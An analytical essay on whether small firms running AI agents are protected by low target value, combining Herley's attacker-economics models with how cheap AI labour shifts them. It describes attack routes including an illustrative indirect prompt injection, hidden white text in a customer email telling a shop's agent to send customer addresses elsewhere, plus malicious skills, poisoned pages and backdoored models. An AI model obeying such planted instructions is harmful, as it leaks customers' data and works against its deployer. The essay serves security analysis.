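# Does low target value protect ordinary deployments of AI agents from attack?

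## What the claim says, and what an ordinary AI agent exposes

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read content and take actions such as sending mail, running code or paying a bill. Its deployer is the person or organisation that runs it for their own purposes. AI companies spent years selling mainly to large enterprises and consumers. Axios's *Anthropic wants small businesses to use Claude* (2026) reported that by May 2026 they were also competing for small businesses. Anthropic's product page for one such offering, *Claude for small business*, says that most owners who use it run businesses of fewer than ten people, and many work alone.

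Small deployers often assume that nobody will bother to attack them because an attack would cost more than it earned. A targeted attack takes separate effort for each victim, so its cost grows in proportion to the number of victims. A mass attack, such as a spam campaign, costs little more against a million targets than against a thousand. Target value is the money an attacker can make from a target, which may differ greatly from what the target is worth to its owner. If a firm's target value is lower than the cost of attacking it, an attacker seeking profit will leave it alone. That reasoning made sense while people did the work by hand, but AI agents weaken it by giving small firms something new to lose and making attackers' labour cheaper.

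### A ten-person shop

Take a shop with ten employees that sells bicycle parts online. Its agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds.

Several companies sell software that does this. According to Gorgias' *AI Agent Actions*, the company's customer-service agent can cancel an unshipped Shopify order and refund it in full, change a delivery address, or send a free replacement to a shopper who writes that a parcel arrived damaged. The agent has permission to read customer data as soon as a shop links Gorgias to its store. Anthropic launched a package in May that connects its Claude model to QuickBooks for bookkeeping, to Google Workspace or Microsoft 365, and to PayPal for invoices, disputes and refunds. According to *Introducing Claude for Small Business*, the owner can approve the plan first or let the job run from end to end.

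The bicycle shop's agent exposes refund money, stock, customers' names and addresses, a mailbox that customers trust, and the keys the agent uses to log in to everything else. The owner can limit some of this. Commslayer's *New AI agent actions*, an announcement from a competing product, shows settings for the largest single refund and for a daily total. If the owner allows $40 a refund and $200 a day, an attacker who controls the refund function can take at most $200 a day, and somebody will probably notice within the week. The cap doesn't protect the customer list or the mailbox, and an owner who sets no cap has never worked out the shop's target value.

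### "Nobody would bother with us"

People thought this way about their computers long before they had agents. In *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Wash (2010) identified eight informal theories of viruses and hackers among home users and showed how people used them to justify ignoring expert advice. In *The Scrap Value of a Hacked PC, Revisited* (Krebs on Security, 2012), the journalist Brian Krebs described repeatedly meeting owners who argued that a hacker would have no use for their computer because they did no banking on it, stored nothing sensitive there and used it only for email.

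Many small firms still believe they are unlikely targets. auDA, which runs Australia's .au internet domain, surveyed 408 small-business owners and managers for *Too small to be a target* (2026). One in three thought their business was too small for anyone to target, although 92% of the businesses held personal or sensitive data and 72% had used AI. In a survey by Coalition, a cyber-insurance company, 64% of small businesses did not consider themselves an attractive target, yet 79% had experienced at least one attack in the previous five years. Those two figures conflict less than they seem to, because an owner who received a mass phishing email can truthfully report an attack and still be right that nobody singled out the firm. ESET, which sells security software, thinks the myth is a thing of the past, but adds that many small firms still struggle with basic security. Insurers and security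 vendors benefit when small firms worry, so auDA's one in three is probably the most reliable of these figures, at least for Australia.

The claim "Nobody would bother with us" combines three separate hopes: that no attacker will find the shop, that one who does will not think it worth the effort, and that one who breaks in will find nothing to sell. Critics had questioned all three before anyone sold AI agents to shops.

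A shop's low value does not hide it from attackers. Data Privacy Monitor's *When Obscurity Is Not a Defense* (2018) explains that organisations that have suffered a breach often ask why they were chosen, when in many cases nobody had singled them out. Criminals send phishing mail to organisations of every size, plant malicious code on popular websites, buy advertising space for it, and scan the whole internet for machines with known weaknesses. AutoSploit, a tool that had appeared the month before, linked a search engine for internet-connected systems to a database of known exploits, so that even an unskilled attacker could find vulnerable machines and break into them automatically. The operator of such a scan learns whose machine it is only afterwards, if at all. A shop may escape a scan if it exposes nothing to the internet, but not because its takings are modest.

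The claim compares what an attack costs with what it is likely to bring in, so it depends on the attacker's costs as well as the target's value. By 2011 it had drawn a counter-argument based on the "long tail", the idea that a great many small items can add up to more than a few large ones. By a rule of thumb, large enterprises made up perhaps a fifth of potential victims. The rest were small and mid-sized firms with weaker defences, and an attacker could target them in bulk with spam, malicious banner adverts or ready-made malware such as Zeus, which criminals used to steal funds from small businesses. This argument was a forecast, and it covered only bulk attacks. Nobody had shown that spending hours on a single small shop would be profitable, so low value might still offer some protection against that kind of attack.

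A low-value target may also, almost by definition, give an attacker nothing to sell, but owners are bad judges of this because they think of what they would miss, while a thief thinks of what somebody will pay for. Krebs charted the uses of a hacked PC and argued that nearly every part of the machine, and of its owner's online life, had a criminal market. One vendor alone offered dozens of tools for checking whether accounts at Amazon, PayPal, Skype and other services were valid. Wash's home users faced a similar trade, in which attackers gathered their computers into botnets, networks of hijacked machines, and used them against third parties, so the owner's own files hardly mattered. Ransomware doesn't even need an outside buyer. It locks the owner's files and charges for their return, so whatever they are worth to the owner becomes target value. Krebs's chart leaves out prices, however,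 and the existence of a criminal market for hijacked mailboxes does not make it worthwhile to break into them one at a time.

This protection also starts only after the attacker has got in and found nothing of interest. Data Privacy Monitor describes how attackers corrupted the update process of CCleaner, a popular clean-up program, in 2017, apparently to spy on 12 technology companies. About 2.27 million users' systems received the malicious update, but the attackers sent their second, more intrusive program to only a small fraction of those systems. Almost all users escaped the spying because they were of no interest, but everyone who had installed the update still had an infected system to clean up.

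### Three ways into the shop's agent

The most straightforward way to attack an agent is through the machine or account it runs on. The agent logs in to the mailbox, the store and the payment service with secret keys or tokens. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that attackers can steal these keys when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Whoever holds a key can act as the agent without fooling the model, and the logs will look normal. Little of this is specific to AI. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for evidence from the US standards institute, distinguishes weaknesses that agents share with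 other software, such as faulty login checks, from those that come from the model. Mass scans have long looked for these shared weaknesses.

A newer route is the content that the agent reads. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection as a class of attacks in which a language model follows instructions embedded in untrusted outside content that enters its input during normal work. It works because the model receives the deployer's instructions and the fetched text together and has no dependable way to tell which of them has authority. In the bicycle shop, for example, someone might send an email about a late parcel and add a paragraph in white type on a white background, telling the agent to look up the last fifty orders and mail the names and addresses elsewhere. When the agent opens the email, the hidden paragraph enters the model's input with the rest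 of the text. If the model treats that paragraph as part of its job, it calls the order lookup and the mail tool, both of which it already has permission to use. The attacker doesn't have to steal a password or touch the shop's computers. NIST calls this type of attack agent hijacking.

A successful injection differs from ordinary cheating because it makes the agent follow somebody else's instructions instead of the shop's. A customer who falsely reports a damaged parcel to get a free replacement is committing an old fraud that also works on human clerks. The agent that sends the replacement is still applying the shop's policy, but to false information.

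An attacker who uses injection does not need access to the conversation between the agent and its owner. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only needs to be able to place content somewhere in the agent's surroundings, such as in a web page, email, document or database record. That makes the method suitable for mass attacks. *AgentSys* (2026), a paper on defending agents, points out that an attacker can plant poisoned instructions across many pages and compromise several agents without contacting any of them. If the bicycle shop's agent also checks suppliers' websites for stock, an attacker who has altered one of those sites can reach the shop without knowing that it exists.

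The remaining route of attack is through the agent's components: plugins, software packages and the model itself. Many agents now use "skills", packaged instructions that tell an agent what to do and which tools to use. *The SMB cybersecurity squeeze* (2026), published on ESET's own news site, WeLiveSecurity, reports that the company scanned almost 900,000 skills from popular repositories between March and May 2026. More than 25,000 were suspicious, and more than 3,000, or roughly one in 300, were outright malicious. Nobody knows how many people installed them, so the count doesn't show how many victims there were. Checking a skill at installation is not enough, because the publisher of a harmless skill can change it later. The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones, and that agents more often choose tools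 with persuasive descriptions. According to NIST, models can also have poisoned training data or deliberately planted backdoors.

One scenario in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance resembles the bicycle shop. An organisation has an agent that sorts customer-support tickets and retrieves account information. It adds a scheduling component from another company without checking what access the component needs. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on permissions it obtained at start-up instead of asking again for each request, and the attacker moves from there to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies invented this case to illustrate a risk, so it isn't evidence that such attacks happen to small firms, but it does show how one careless connection can expose everything the agent can reach. Few small firms could catch this. In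 ESET's survey of 4,400 decision-makers at small and mid-size businesses, 40% of the businesses had no policy on AI.

Obscurity protects a shop less against these newer routes than it did against scans. A scanner has to reach the shop's own machines, but with poisoned web pages and malicious skills, the shop's agent, or the employee who sets it up, fetches the attacker's material.

### Attacks by agents and attacks on agents

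Attackers use AI agents against small firms, and they may also attack the agents that small firms run. Evidence about one threat is easily mistaken for evidence about the other. WeLiveSecurity treats them as separate, growing risks. NIST made the same distinction in January 2026, when it asked for information on the security of agents and excluded feedback on their misuse for cyberattacks.

Suppose investigators found that one criminal had used an AI agent to break into two hundred small firms through unpatched firewalls. That would be good evidence that small firms had become worth the effort, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had attacked an agent belonging to one of them. A count of web pages with hidden instructions is direct evidence about the exposure of agents, but it doesn't show that attackers used AI, since a person may have written a single paragraph by hand and copied it onto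 thousands of pages.

Attacks by AI agents matter even to a deployer whose own agent no one has targeted yet. The shop's agent runs on an ordinary computer and uses ordinary accounts, so anything that makes it easier to break into small firms also makes it easier to reach the agent that way. An intruder looking for the mailbox may find the agent's keys too. AI could also do the manual work of a tailored injection, such as reading the shop's refund policy, writing a believable complaint and trying again if it fails. If that work takes attackers almost no effort, the shop becomes a more worthwhile target even though its revenue has not changed.

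The reward for an attack may also change. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that agents often gather user information, company data and keys to other services in one place, which makes them attractive to attackers. A shop with records scattered over six programs might be a poor target, but it could become a better one after connecting all six to an agent. An attacker with cheap labour still needs a buyer, though, and one who controls a refund agent with a $200 daily limit still has to find a way to turn that control into money.

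## Economic models of why most targets are left alone

A shop owner who thinks nobody would bother attacking the shop is making an economic argument that security researchers have developed more carefully. Much of this work comes from Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, who tried between 2010 and 2014 to explain why so many careless people come to no harm.

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley ask why few users lost accounts when many had poor security. In one survey, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts and 41% shared passwords with others. More than half of Windows users still ran Windows XP, which was nine years old, and 80% of users had an unpatched version of Flash. Yet estimates put the share of users who lost control of an account each year below 5%.

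There are too few attackers to target every internet user persistently. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), Herley points out that two billion users would outnumber even two million criminals by a thousand to one, and that two million would be about a third of the number of software developers in the world. The security engineers' saying that a system is only as strong as its weakest link fits one defender facing one attacker who keeps trying until something works, but it doesn't fit the whole internet. If it held for everyone, most users would have lost their accounts repeatedly. Attackers have to choose their targets, and those who want money will choose by profit.

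### The profit condition

Herley's starting point is that an attack is worth repeating only if

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain from an attack and C is what an attack costs. The average runs over all attempts, including the failures. The cost covers finding the victim and turning access into money as well as the break-in itself.

If each attempt costs C, a share p of attempts succeed, and each success earns V, the average gain per attempt is p × V, so the attack is profitable only when V is greater than C/p. Suppose an attacker spends $50 worth of time on each small shop and gets money out of one in 20. Each success then has to bring in more than $1,000 to cover the 19 failures as well. Spending $50 to attack a shop with a very weak password and $400 to steal would be profitable, but the attacker can't tell beforehand which shops are like that.

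The condition can rule out targets only if attacks cost something. Herley gives several reasons to think they do, though people often talk about cybercrime as if it were free. If an attack cost nothing, criminals would aim it at everybody all the time, and spam would have crowded out all other internet traffic. A script that finds dozens of victims today won't necessarily find dozens more tomorrow, and cashing in takes work that a script can't do. Herley concludes that cost is the main limit on what attackers do.

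The difference between mass and targeted attacks can be written in the same terms. Let C(N) be the total cost of attacking N targets. For a mass attack, which Herley calls scalable,

C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N)

where ≪ means "much less than". For a targeted attack, C(N) is proportional to N.

Herley points out that although we see mass attacks every day, few types of attack can be carried out that way, because any attack that needs even a little work on each victim is excluded. That rules out watching somebody type a password, researching a person before writing to them, and guessing a password from the name of a favourite team. Some frauds begin as mass attacks but later require work on each victim. The "Nigerian" email scam, which promises a share of a fortune in return for an advance payment, starts with a mass mailing, but each person who replies then takes up hours of the scammer's time. Attackers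 also can't send something to millions of people discreetly, so defenders notice and respond, and other criminals copy the idea.

### Why a targeted attacker needs rich and visible victims

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley compared two imaginary criminals with the same budget. Carl runs mass attacks and Klara works on one victim at a time. Each earns N × Y × V, where N is the number of people attacked, Y is the yield (the share who fall for the attack) and V is the average amount taken from each victim. Carl attacks far more people, so Klara can match his earnings only if her Y × V exceeds his by the same factor.

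Slides from TU Dresden that summarise the paper estimate the gap using a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million messages and earned about $2,800. They assume that the campaign broke even, so each message cost $0.000008. If Klara spends an hour on each person at the US minimum wage, the same $2,800 pays for 386 attempts, so Carl reaches about 900,000 times as many people.

Whether Klara can compete with Carl depends on how badly his messages perform. Herley cites a yield of eight buyers per hundred million messages for drug spam, or 28 sales from 350 million. To match that, Klara would need to sell to about 7% of her 386 people. That is difficult but not absurd, and Herley concedes that yields as low as Carl's leave her a chance. Valuing her time at the minimum wage is also a generous assumption. A criminal who valued an hour at a tenth of that could approach ten times as many people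 and would need less than 1% of them to buy.

Klara has much less room to raise her yield in phishing. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%. Personalising multiplied the yield by 4.5, which does little to make up for a reach 100,000 times smaller. Even emails that fooled every recipient would have multiplied the yield by only about six.

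Carl might try to combine the two methods by personalising his messages. This pays if the extra cost per message is less than the extra yield times the value of a victim. If personalising raised the spam campaign's yield by the same factor of 4.5, revenue per message would rise from $0.000008 to $0.000036, so Carl could spend at most $0.000028 personalising each one. The slides give a slightly lower limit, $0.00002. Neither amount would pay for any human work. Even a fraud that earned a hundred times as much per message could spend only about a quarter of a cent on personalising each one. Personalising therefore had to be fully automatic to be worthwhile. Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026), in *Attack Once, Compromise All?*, remark that Herley's view of it as unprofitable might no longer hold now that AI exists.

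Klara's position also gets worse over time. Carl and others like him sell so many hijacked computers and stolen passwords that prices fall. Carl can respond by sending more messages, but Klara can't increase her volume the same way because each victim still takes her an hour.

She can solve this problem by attacking people who are worth far more than average, but only if value is both concentrated and visible. A few targets have to hold most of the value, because if everybody were worth the same, researching targets would be no better than picking names at random. She also has to be able to tell from outside who those targets are. Herley said at the conference where he presented the paper that "non-scalable attacks have to be selective attacks," according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

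Wealth and fame are both concentrated and fairly visible, so Klara can find targets worth pursuing, but most people are of no use to her. In the paper's abstract, Herley puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2%, which looks too low. Florêncio and Herley report in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-Crime Surveys* that the richest 1% and the poorest 90% each hold about a third of US wealth. The 9% in between must hold the remaining third, so their average wealth is nearly four times the overall mean. The share above average is therefore probably several times Herley's figure. His argument still holds, because it needs only a minority worth pursuing and a large majority who would lower Klara's average return.

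A more serious weakness is that the argument compares Klara, the targeted attacker, with Carl, the mass attacker. Herley advises a targeted attacker who earns less than a mass attacker to change tactics, which assumes that she can. Someone with time and a persuasive manner but no network of hijacked computers may keep attacking small victims as long as she earns more per hour than she would elsewhere. The comparison explains why targeted attacks are a poor business to enter, but for any particular small firm, it matters more whether attacking it would be profitable.

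### The dog's name

Mass attackers face a constraint of their own, and Florêncio and Herley's 2011 paper is mainly about this. A mass attacker picks one method and tries it on everybody. Leaving aside some notation, the expected profit is

(1 − s) · Σ pᵢGᵢ − C(N)

Here pᵢ is the chance that person i falls for this method, Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that person, and the sum runs over all N people attacked. s is the chance that a bank or another service stops the fraud after the person falls for it. Each person's precautions lower their own pᵢ, and the attacker's profit depends on the sum over everyone attacked. Florêncio and Herley call this a sum-of-effort defence. A mass attacker can't profitably look for each person's weakest point, as an attacker targeting one person could, and so has to use a method that works on enough people at once.

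Their example is a user whose password is the dog's name. Security advice commonly warns against this, but in a survey they cite, 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date. If such a user has $100 in the bank, the money seems easy to steal.

Florêncio and Herley then calculate what such an attack would earn. Suppose that 1% of people use their dog's name as their banking password, and that a program can automatically find the dog's name for 1% of people, for instance on a social network, and the bank username for 1%. Multiplying the three gives one account broken into for every million people attacked. A method this simple would also attract competitors. If 100 criminals use it, they all get into the same few accounts and must share the takings, which cuts each one's average by another factor of 100. Instead of the easy $100, each criminal averages $0.000001 per person attacked.

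The percentages are made up, and multiplying them assumes that the three habits are unrelated. Someone who posts their dog's name in public may well be more likely to use one username everywhere. That would make the attack more profitable than the example suggests, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The example's figure of a millionth of a dollar would still need a large correction before the attack could support a business.

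The same reasoning applies to reused passwords. To open bank accounts with a thousand stolen Facebook passwords, an attacker needs some of the owners to have reused their password at their bank. The attacker also has to find each person's bank and username without reading through a thousand profiles by hand. If 1% of people use the same password for both and the username can be found for 1%, the thousand passwords give a one-in-ten chance of opening even one bank account.

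One consequence is that a common precaution also protects people who don't take it. If most people take a precaution, the attack it blocks stops being profitable and criminals drop it. Those who never took the precaution escape it too, but they could lose this protection without doing anything differently. Florêncio and Herley add that everybody can be careless at the same time, provided they are careless in different ways. Dogs' names, birthdays and football teams are all bad passwords, but each may be too rare to make an attack on it profitable. Shops that all install the same agent with the same settings have less of this protection, because they share any weaknesses.

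### Picking targets out of a crowd

An attacker who lacks the resources to attack or study everyone has to guess who is worth attacking. Herley treated this as a classification problem, like deciding from a scan who has a disease.

Call a target viable if the attacker can both break in and make more money from it than the attack costs. Being rich is not enough, because a millionaire whose bank reverses every fraudulent transfer is not viable. In a population of N targets, let d be the density, meaning the share that is viable. The attacker can't see viability directly, but can see things that hint at it, such as an address, an occupation or the software a firm uses. Going by those hints, the attacker ends up attacking a share tp of the viable targets (the true positives) and a share fp of the others (the false positives). That makes d · tp · N successful attacks and (1 − d) · fp · N failures.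 If at least a share T of all attacks must succeed for the business to pay, then

d · tp / (d · tp + (1 − d) · fp) ≥ T

When d and T are both small, this simplifies to

tp / fp ≥ T / d

Herley gives an example in which one target in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. T/d is then 0.05 divided by 0.0001, or 500, so the attacker has to find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among viable targets as among the rest.

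It helps to put this in terms of firms. Among a million small firms, 100 are viable. Suppose the attacker finds a sign that picks out 50 of those 100. To keep to one success in 20, the same sign may wrongly pick out at most 950 of the other 999,900, which is fewer than one in a thousand. "Sells bicycle parts" or "takes PayPal" won't come close. (The exact ratio here is 526; the simpler formula loses a little.)

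Medicine gives some idea of how hard this is. By the figures Herley quotes, mammograms correctly flag 94% of cancers and wrongly flag 6.5% of healthy women, a ratio of about 14.5. For diagnosing appendicitis, the ratio is about 7.8. Doctors reached those ratios after decades of work with millions of known cases. A ratio of 500 is far higher, even though the comparison is a little unfair because a criminal, unlike a doctor, can ignore every case that isn't obvious.

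Clues that a target is viable become much less useful to an attacker as viable targets become rarer. If one target in 100 is viable, a set of clues might give the attacker a 90% chance of having found one. If only one in 100,000 is viable, the same clues give a chance of about 0.9%. Herley gives 0.09%, but he used an approximation that is inaccurate for probabilities as high as 90%.

Attackers can nearly always meet the condition by being more selective. They can rank everyone by how promising they look and attack only the very top of the list, where the ratio of true to false positives is best. Most viable targets escape because they look ordinary and so rank too low to be attacked.

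Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), calculated what share of viable people an attacker would attack to make the most profit. He assumed that the attacker could rank a viable person above a non-viable one 90% of the time, and that a success earned nine times what a failed attack cost. The most profitable plan was to attack about 82% of the viable people when one person in ten was viable, but only 34% when one in 100 was. A tenfold drop in the number of viable people therefore reduced the number of victims by a factor of 24.

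At lower densities the attacker's skill matters enormously. Suppose that one person in 100,000 is viable, so that a population of 200 million contains 2,000 of them, and that a success earns 100 times the cost of an attack. Herley's curves imply the following for an attacker looking for the greatest profit:

| How often the attacker ranks a viable person above a non-viable one | Share of viable people attacked | Out of 2,000 |
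|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.19% | about 4 |
| 95% | 3.5% | about 70 |
| 99% | 32% | about 640 |

The other viable people would all have fallen for the attack and returned a hundred times what it cost. The attacker leaves them alone because reaching them would also mean paying to attack too many people who aren't viable.

To reach the bottom row of the table by learning from experience, an attacker needs many examples of viable people. When viable people are rare, the attacker already needs a good method to find any, which Herley calls a Catch-22.

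An attacker can also run out of money before the first success. Suppose an attack succeeds once in a thousand tries and earns 1,000 times the cost of a try when it does. The attacker has a 37% chance of failing on all of the first 1,000 tries. At $20 a try, they would then have lost $20,000 without knowing whether the plan was bad or they were just unlucky. An attacker with only $10,000 would have about a 60% chance of going broke before the first success. Herley therefore expects real attackers to be even more cautious than the most profitable plan would require.

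People are also safer when different groups are vulnerable to different methods of attack. In one of Herley's examples, if there is a single method, an attacker would attack 34% of viable people. If the same people are split into 20 equal groups, each vulnerable only to its own method, the attacker does best to attack about 2% of them, even though nobody has become more careful.

An attacker can sort people with less effort by letting them sort themselves. In a catalogue of scam emails, Herley found that 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% named a different West African country, although many readers knew the story as a joke. He suggests that this helps the scammer. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but each reply takes hours to handle, so the scammer wants replies only from people gullible enough to send money. A more believable story would attract more people who take up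 the scammer's time and then back out. Herley inferred this from the emails, not from scammers' accounts, and habit or copying might explain the wording just as well. But the method works in principle, and the attacker doesn't need a visible sign of viability to use it.

All these calculations assume that attacking everyone is unprofitable. If G is the net gain from a viable target, attacking everyone becomes profitable when d exceeds C/(G + C). When 1% of targets are viable, this happens if the net gain is more than 99 times the cost of an attack. Target selection then no longer protects anyone. Cheap AI labour matters here because it lowers C, and T with it.

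### Access is not money

A criminal who gets into an account still has to turn that access into money. Krebs's chart of the uses of a hacked PC didn't include prices, but Herley supplied some. Buyers of infected computers in rich countries reportedly paid $100 to $180 per thousand, or 10 to 18 cents each. One network of hijacked machines sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Sellers of stolen bank logins asked fractions of a penny for each dollar in the account.

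That last price reflects the difficulty of keeping stolen money. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief who moves the money to another account is likely to lose it again. Thieves usually get around this with a money mule, a person who accepts the transfer and sends the money on by an irreversible method, such as Western Union. Many mules don't know that they are helping a thief. When the bank takes back the original transfer, the mule is left with the loss. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before payments start to bounce. Recruiting mules is therefore much harder to scale up than stealing passwords, so there are far more stolen passwords than anyone can use.

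Herley thought most passwords for accounts other than bank accounts were worthless. A thief with somebody's social-network account could pretend to be the owner, stranded in London without a wallet, and ask the owner's friends for money, but would have to talk to each friend separately. Estimates that Herley quotes put the worldwide takings of that scam at $10 million, compared with $97 million for fake antivirus software. A thief can use an email account to reset a bank password, but still needs a mule to move the stolen money, and mules are scarce.

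A target may therefore be worth far less to an attacker than to its owner. Attackers once spent several hours getting into the accounts of the journalist Mat Honan and then wiped several of his devices. Honan said he had been lucky, because they could have used his email to reach his bank. Herley replied that this was "almost certainly wrong", and that anybody who tried to make money from that access would have been disappointed. He may be right about the money, but Honan still lost what was on his devices. Low target value makes an attack less likely, but it doesn't reduce the harm to the owner if one happens.

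The same limit applies in part to the bicycle shop's agent. An attacker who sends refunds to a handful of cards will run short of cards, much as a password thief runs short of mules. An attacker who gets free replacement parts needs an address to receive them and then has to sell them.

Ransomware fits Herley's account much less well because it avoids most of the difficulties he describes. The victim pays the attacker directly, so the attacker doesn't need a mule, and cryptocurrency payments can't be reversed. Herley gave ransomware a single sentence in 2014, calling it a possible strategy that works best on people without good backups. His prices are also more than a decade old and mostly concern consumers, so they are a poor guide to what a business account would sell for today.

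### Where the models stop

The models cover attackers who want money and have no connection to the victim. Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude attacks motivated by revenge, jealousy, curiosity or a desire for fame, as well as the patient campaigns known as advanced persistent threats. A bookkeeper who wants revenge after being dismissed by the bicycle shop would target it whether or not it ranked in the top 2% of targets. The bookkeeper also knows how the shop works, so finding a weak point would take little effort.

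Florêncio and Herley also wrote about consumers, not companies. US consumers generally get their money back after a fraudulent transfer or card payment, and they take this as a sign that banks are good at catching fraud. One warning sign they list is a payment to a stranger. A shop pays strangers every week, so the same check would probably be less useful to the shop's bank.

Sorting attacks into two kinds by how their cost grows is rather coarse. Hetzel and colleagues, who study electronic voting, object that attacks can scale in other ways. Some achieve nothing until the attacker has done a certain amount of work, and then affect everyone at once. One of their examples is the system browsers use to check that they have reached the right website. Many people trust the same central authority, so anyone who steals its secret key can deceive all of them. In a decentralised alternative, where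 users vouch for one another, stealing the best-connected user's key would directly affect about 2.4% of the network, though the theft might be just as laborious. An expensive targeted attack can therefore still reach a small firm if the target is a supplier that thousands of firms share, as happened to CCleaner's users.

Even within the models, low value gives no protection against mass attacks, which reach everybody. Herley writes that everybody needs to defend against them. He would let people ignore only targeted attacks whose viable victims are rare, hard to recognise or hard to turn into money. He gives the example of an attacker standing close enough to read a screen.

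Herley also allowed for exceptions among targeted attacks. He wrote that when criminals are clearly profiting from a category of target, such as small businesses in the US, that category needs extra defences. He accepted that such judgements have to be partly retroactive, so the first firms attacked in a newly profitable category get no warning.

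## What cheap automation changes in those models

In these models a person carries out each targeted attack, and the price of that person's time keeps attackers away from most small firms. If an AI agent does the work for a few dollars, the formulas stay the same but the numbers in them change. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) write in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that attackers have had to choose between careful work on a few valuable targets and crude automated attacks on thousands. They expect AI agents to remove the need to choose, since an attacker who can adapt an attack to thousands of systems at little extra cost needs only a small share of attempts to succeed.

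Brundage and colleagues predicted much of this in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), years before language models could do such work. They wrote that attackers often have to trade the scale of an attack against its effectiveness, and that AI could make this trade-off "less acute". Their main example was spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a personal message to one victim. Finding a suitable victim, researching their contacts and writing something believable take skilled labour. If software did part of that work, attackers could send personal messages in bulk, even in languages they don't speak, and targets that had never justified the effort might become worthwhile.

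They also forecast two opposing trends, with attackers becoming less selective in choosing targets and attacks becoming more finely targeted. Which trend is stronger matters a good deal to small firms, and it depends on the cost of attacking a firm compared with the cost of finding out whether it has anything worth taking.

### Which costs fall

An attacker has to choose a target, break in, turn the access into money and avoid getting caught. AI agents lower these costs unevenly.

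Attackers could already find machines quickly. Murphy and Stone (2025) note in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that a scan of the whole IPv4 address space, the older and still widely used range of internet addresses, takes a few minutes. The laborious part was working out what a machine was, who owned it and whether the owner had money. An AI agent can match scan results against public records and probe a system to find out which version of a program it runs. This makes clues easier to collect but no more informative. If a shop with an uncapped refund agent looks the same from outside as one with a $40 limit, collecting clues faster won't help an attacker tell them apart.

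The cost of breaking in probably falls furthest. Writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, costs about the same whether the flawed software has ten users or ten million, so attackers concentrated on popular software. Zhuo and colleagues expect cheaper exploits to make obscure programs worth attacking too. Slow updating also becomes riskier. The public notice that accompanies a security fix usually leaves out the details an attacker needs, which used to give users some time to update. Murphy and Stone describe a researcher who got a working attack by asking GPT-4 to study the fix for a flaw in a remote-login library. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

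To turn access into money, an attacker has to find something valuable and then get paid for it, and AI helps much more with the first task. Criminals have relied on generic methods such as ransomware because studying each victim cost too much, according to Zhuo and colleagues, and an agent that can read through a firm's documents, images and recordings could pick out whatever is most valuable. That would raise the target's value as well as lower the attacker's costs. To get paid, however, the attacker still needs a bank account, a mule or a buyer, which a language model doesn't supply.

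AI makes it easier for attackers to stay hidden in some ways. Investigators often identify attackers by their habits, such as the malware they reuse, the hours they work and the way they name files. Murphy and Stone point out that an agent can write new code for each attack and work around the clock. Many attackers also move slowly to avoid setting off alarms, and automation reduces the labor cost of waiting for weeks. But an attacker who rents a commercial model gives the company that runs it a chance to notice the attack. Attackers can avoid that by running a downloadable model on their own machines.

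### Ten thousand deployments

Attacking 10,000 firms costs $5 million at $500 an attempt and $30,000 at $3 an attempt. Both are targeted attacks by Herley's definition, because the cost grows in proportion to the number of targets. A $3 attempt is also still about 375,000 times as expensive as one of the spam messages in the earlier comparison. But if the price of an attempt falls far enough, small firms can lose their protection even if attacks remain targeted in this sense.

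An invented example shows where the thresholds lie. Suppose that 10,000 small firms each run an AI agent and that one attempt in 12 succeeds. A successful attack could earn $20,000 at 100 of the firms, $1,000 at another 900, and $40 at the remaining 9,000. The $40 is about the size of a single refund under the bicycle shop's cap.

| Cost per attempt | Break-even value | Deployments worth attacking |
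|---|---|---|
| $500 | $6,000 | the 100 worth $20,000 |
| $25 | $300 | those 100 and the 900 worth $1,000 |
| $3 | $36 | all 10,000 |
| $3, plus $10 of human work to cash in each success | $46 | the 100 and the 900 |

The break-even value is C/p, as before, which here is 12 times the cost of an attempt. In the last row the attacker also spends $10 on each success, perhaps to pay someone to collect and resell the goods. Even that small amount of human labour makes the $40 deployments unprofitable again.

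The 9,000 low-value deployments were barely profitable to begin with. At $3 an attempt, attacking all of them costs $27,000 and brings in $30,000 from 750 successes. Attacking the 900 deployments in the middle costs $2,700 and brings in $75,000. In this example, cheap automation matters most to deployers in the middle, whose deployments were unprofitable to attack at $500 an attempt but are highly profitable at $3.

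The table also assumes that the attacker can tell the three groups apart. An attacker who can't has to choose targets at random. The average deployment is worth $326, so the expected return is about $27 per attempt. The attacker loses about $473 per attempt on average if each one costs $500, but makes about $2 if each one costs $25, even though attacks on the 9,000 small deployments still lose money.

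At $25 an attempt, avoiding the small deployments saves the attacker $195,000, so it is worth spending up to $19.50 on each of the 10,000 deployments to find out whether it is small. At $3 an attempt with $10 of human work per success, avoiding them saves only $4,500, or 45 cents per deployment. If checking costs more than that, the attacker does better to attack every deployment. Once inside a $40 deployment, the attacker will also spend the $10 to cash it in, because the $3 is already spent and there is still $30 to gain. Low value protects a deployer only if the attacker can detect it cheaply, and the attacker has less reason to check as attempts get cheaper. The less discriminate attacker that Brundage and colleagues describe does better than one who checks first, unless checking gets cheaper as fast as attacking does.

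### A much easier selection problem

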